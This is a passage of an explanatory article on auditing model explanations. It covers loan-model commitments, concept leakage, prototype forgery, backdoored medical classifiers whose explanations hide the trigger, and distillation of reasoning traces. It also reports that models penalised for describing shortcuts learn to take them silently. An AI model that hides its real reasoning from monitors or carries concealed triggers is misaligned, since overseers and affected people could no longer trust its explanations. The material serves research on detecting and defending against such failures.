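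A commitment also has to be the same for everyone. A bank could commit to one tree for young applicants and another for older ones, and prove each decision from the matching tree. Publishing a single string in a public register would prevent this. Customers could also compare strings, which, unlike refusal letters, would not reveal their income or savings.

A proof also doesn't show why the bank chose this tree over an equally accurate one, or whether a test in the tree stands in for something the bank isn't allowed to use. If the tree tests for a bank account at least seven years old instead of an age of at least 25, the proofs work just as well.

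Decisions made outside the model are the hardest to detect. Suppose a manager approves a loan for a 22-year-old relative whose application the tree would reject. The bank can't produce a valid proof for that loan, but the relative has no reason to ask for one, and everyone who does ask receives a valid proof. A regulator could find such cases by requiring a proof for every loan and checking the proofs against the bank's accounts.

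## Do neural networks built to be readable share these properties?

Neural networks built to be readable share these properties only partly. A person can read everything a short decision tree does, but these networks usually have one readable step that relies on an unreadable one. The advantages of a readable model shrink as more of the computation happens outside the readable part. People mostly use these networks for images and other data on which short trees and points scores don't predict well enough.

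### Three ways to build in an explanation

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision from a list of named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions, an encoder *g* that turns the input *x* into concept values and a head *f* that turns those values into a prediction:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Suppose a bank's encoder reads a year of an applicant's transactions and gives values between 0 and 1 for "steady income", "regular saver" and "often overdrawn". The head then adds up points for the three concepts. A reader can follow how the points are added up, but not how the encoder arrived at 0.7 for "regular saver".

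A prototype network compares parts of the input with stored examples, called prototypes, and adds up points for the matches. It might classify a photograph as a particular bird because the wing matches a wing from a training picture.

A self-explaining network multiplies each feature or concept *h<sub>i</sub>* by a weight and adds up the results, like a points score. The difference is that a neural network sets the weights θ<sub>i</sub> separately for each input:

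$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

| Design | What a person can read | What a person can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | The concept values and the points for each | How the encoder gets the values |
| Prototype network | The stored examples, the match scores and the points | What makes two things match |
| Self-explaining network | The weights for one input | Why this input gets these weights, and how the network gets any learned concepts |

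### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept's value can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. In the bank's model, 0.9 and 0.7 both seem to mean that the applicant saves regularly. If the encoder gives 0.9 to savers aged 25 or over and 0.7 to younger ones, the head can reject anyone below 0.8. The model then discriminates by age, although age isn't one of its concepts. This can happen without any dishonesty, because training rewards accurate predictions and the extra information may improve them.

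*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal test. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* the model's value for it and *Y* the correct answer. The concept leaks information about the task when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Checking that the concepts are accurate doesn't rule this out, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. In the bank's case, the encoder correctly identifies every regular saver.

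*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage of four designs, using one training run for each:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

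The energy-based model scores near zero on leakage because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Its concepts could be free of leakage and still explain nothing about the decision. An auditor who measured only leakage would rate this model safest, even though its explanation is the least informative of the four.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test, retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels so that every training picture has another picture's labels. The concepts then give no information about what is in the picture, so a model that relied on their meaning would be right only 10% of the time with ten kinds of object. One existing design, the label-free concept bottleneck, did much better than that because its head picks up information about the answer from the exact concept values. The paper's own design showed no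 sign of this leakage.

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the head uses it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. The bank's encoder could still pass on an applicant's age by marking young savers as "not a regular saver". But the applicant would recognize that mistake in the refusal letter, so rounding also makes leakage easier to catch.

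Preventing leakage can also make the model less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that a head that can use only the listed concepts may predict much worse if the list omits something important. This may give an honest owner a good reason to tolerate some leakage, but a dishonest owner can cite it too.

### Birds that match car parts

Prototype networks are persuasive because people can see the resemblance between the input and the stored example. But the network compares lists of numbers, not pictures. In ProtoViT, a recent prototype network, each prototype consists of up to four small patches. If θ<sub>k</sub> is the list of numbers for a stored patch and *z<sub>k</sub>* the list for the matching patch of the new picture, the match score is

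$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\theta_k\cdot z_k}{\lVert\theta_k\rVert\,\lVert z_k\rVert}.$$

Each term is at most 1, so a perfect match scores 4. Two patches can score highly without looking alike to a person.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, exploited this. They trained ProtoViT to recognise bird species, replaced every prototype with the closest-scoring part of a photograph of a car, and trained the network a little more. They did this with three versions of the network:

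| Version | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

In one case, the DeiT-Small version identified a bird mainly because its eye matched a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype seemed to match black wings with black car doors, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that this interpretation is also a guess at what the network has learned. They argue that people make the same sort of guess about ordinary bird prototypes, but find it more convincing because the pictures look right.

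A car headlight in an explanation of a bird would fool nobody, so a forger would choose more plausible pictures. Baniecki and Biecek also tried prototypes from bird species that the network had never been trained to recognise. Accuracy was between 79.7% and 85.6%, and most people wouldn't notice anything odd in the explanations. The attack requires full access to the model, so the risk comes more from owners and developers than from outsiders.

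### A trigger that the explanation leaves out

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network. A backdoor makes a model change its answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. Here the triggers were small patches in the corner of a medical image, and the task was to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, or bone X-rays as abnormal or normal.

They trained the network further, mainly to give the opposite diagnosis whenever a trigger was present while keeping its explanation close to the one the original network gave for the same image without the trigger. Across two datasets and three versions of the network, the trigger changed 75% to 91% of diagnoses. The attack worked best on skin lesions, where 91% of diagnoses changed and accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about five points.

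A second attack also changed the explanation, so that the network highlighted convincing but false evidence for the new diagnosis. It worked on 78% to 97% of images. Some attempts failed because the network highlighted the trigger itself, but this happened only with a particular trigger or a particular corner of the image.

Inspecting every prototype wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of the pictures that illustrate them contains a trigger. By contrast, if a bank wanted its loan tree to approve any application with a certain mark, the tree would need a branch that tests for the mark, and anyone with the tree could see that branch.

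Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottlenecks to resist these attacks better. An owner can't replace a labelled concept with a picture of a car, and people can compare a named concept with the image more easily than they can interpret a highlighted patch. They infer this from the design and didn't attack any concept bottlenecks. Leakage gives some reason for doubt, because a trigger could in principle move a concept value from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing how a person would read it.

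### Different weights for different applicants

A self-explaining network can treat its explanations as the bouncer treats his excuses, with a different one for each guest. The loan tree makes the same decisions as a points score with three yes-or-no features. An applicant gets 3 points for an income of at least 5,000, loses 2 for being under 25 and loses 2 for savings below 5,000, and the bank approves any total above zero. If the weights can vary, the bank can hide its use of age:

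| Applicant with income of 8,000 and savings of 3,000 | Income | Under 25 | Low savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, fixed weights | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1, deny |
| Aged 22, varying weights | 3 | 0 | −4 | −1, deny |
| Aged 40, either version | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1, approve |

When the weights vary, the 22-year-old's explanation lists low savings as the only reason, and the arithmetic is correct. Age still decides the outcome because the hidden network uses it to set the weight on savings. The two applicants would have to compare letters to discover that low savings counted twice as much against one of them.

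*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) tries to prevent sudden changes of this kind. It measures how much the weights change between similar inputs *x* and *x′*, relative to the change in the features or concepts:

$$\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\ \frac{\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert}$$

A model with fixed weights scores 0. Between the two applicants, the varying weights change by 2 while one feature changes by 1, giving a ratio of 2. The paper's training method adds a penalty to keep this ratio low. Some penalty often improved the network's accuracy, but strengthening it eventually made the network less accurate.

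Stable weights don't make an explanation reliable if the concepts they apply to are easily changed. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports small input changes that altered the concepts a model extracted, and therefore its explanation, without changing its output. Vadillo and colleagues describe the targets as prototype-based classifiers, so the result may not apply to every self-explaining design. A bank that works from scanned forms could use such an attack to alter a scan too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the application is still refused but the explanation is more convenient for the bank.

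### What a copier gains

The readable part of these networks is as easy to copy as any other readable model. If a service returns 20 concept values and an exact score with each decision, and the head is a weighted sum, a copier can solve for all the head's weights with 21 queries. The encoder is harder to copy, because recovering the exact parameters of even a small deep network can take billions of queries. But a copier may be satisfied with a good imitation, and the explanations probably make that easier to train, because each query provides 20 concept values as well as the decision.

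Prototype networks can also expose their training data, since each stored example usually comes from a training picture. This hardly matters when the pictures show birds, but a bank that justified refusing a loan by showing the applicant a similar customer who had defaulted would be disclosing something about that customer.

A bank could use cryptography to prove that a committed network produced the concept values in a letter and that the head used them correctly, but this wouldn't show that "regular saver" means what the applicant takes it to mean.

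### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model assessing the 22-year-old's application might write that the income is sufficient but the savings are too low, and then recommend a refusal. These steps resemble a path through the loan tree, except that the path is the tree's whole calculation. A language model's written steps influence its answer because they become part of its input, but the rest of the network can influence the answer too, and the text may not mention everything that mattered.

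Training can make a model's written reasoning less complete. If developers penalise the model for describing shortcuts, it can learn to take them without describing them. Researchers who study written reasoning as a way to monitor models therefore often advise developers not to penalise it.

A well-meaning lender could cause the same problem by training a model never to mention age in its reasoning. The model might stop mentioning age but keep using it. Resubmitting a loan application with only the age changed could still reveal this.

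Incomplete reasoning can still help people who want the system to work. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This argument is weaker when the company running the model has something to hide.

### Why laboratories hide the reasoning

Written reasoning also makes a model easier to copy. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Rivals can also distill a company's models without permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes written reasoning as a prime target because it reflects how a model reaches its answers. Companies therefore typically hide the full reasoning from users.

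Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. They come from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September:

| Company named by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
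| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given here |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

These attributions are Anthropic's own, and the companies it names are competitors. But OpenAI has also warned about the problem since early 2025. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, under way by early July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone.

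The laboratories mainly worry that a rival can gain expensive abilities for a fraction of the cost, and that the copy may lack the safeguards that stop people from misusing the original. Neither problem requires a high-fidelity copy, because a distiller wants the original's abilities and not its mistakes.

Full reasoning seems to be better training material than a summary. A Chinese news article, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that in Anthropic's experiments, copies trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for copies trained on summaries. O'Shei reports a similar advantage in OpenAI's tests that persisted after some further training by reinforcement learning (trial and error).

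Both companies say their defences now work much better. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data than before. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, keeping the full text secret may not be enough. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) object in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of these defences stop as soon as the copy has been distilled. When they trained the copies further with reinforcement learning, those made from data easily obtained from existing services improved as much as those made from the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning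 approximately, which a good summary may well do. The advantage OpenAI measured after light reinforcement learning might therefore disappear with more of it.

Hiding the reasoning hurts honest users. O'Shei complains that they pay for this text and need it so they can stop an automated system before it does damage. Another approach is to show users an altered version. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) study ways to rewrite the reasoning so that it is less useful for training and carries a watermark. Users could read this version, but they could no longer treat it as a record of what the model wrote.

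A lender that pads its refusal letters faces a similar conflict, but a padded letter can still contain the complete rule behind the refusal. A language model has no such rule, so it is much harder to say what an honest summary must include. If a bank used a language model to refuse the 22-year-old and sent a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary could omit a remark about age, and even the full reasoning might never have mentioned it.
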